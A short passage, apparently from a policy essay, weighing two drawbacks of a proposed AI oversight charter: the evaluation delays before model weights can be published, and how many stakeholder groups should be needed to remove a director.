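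The charter's other drawback is delay. A developer that provides access on day 10 can publish weights on day 62 if nobody objects. If someone files a challenge that day and wins an interim order, and the board then ignores the ruling, publication may be delayed until day 147, even if the model turns out to be safe. Shorter tests would reduce the delay but give the evaluators less time to find a hidden danger.

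The threshold for removing directors involves a similar choice. If two groups were enough, developers and the companies that buy their models could remove a director for defending unpopular findings. Requiring three groups prevents this, but researchers and civil society cannot remove a negligent director unless one of the other two groups agrees.
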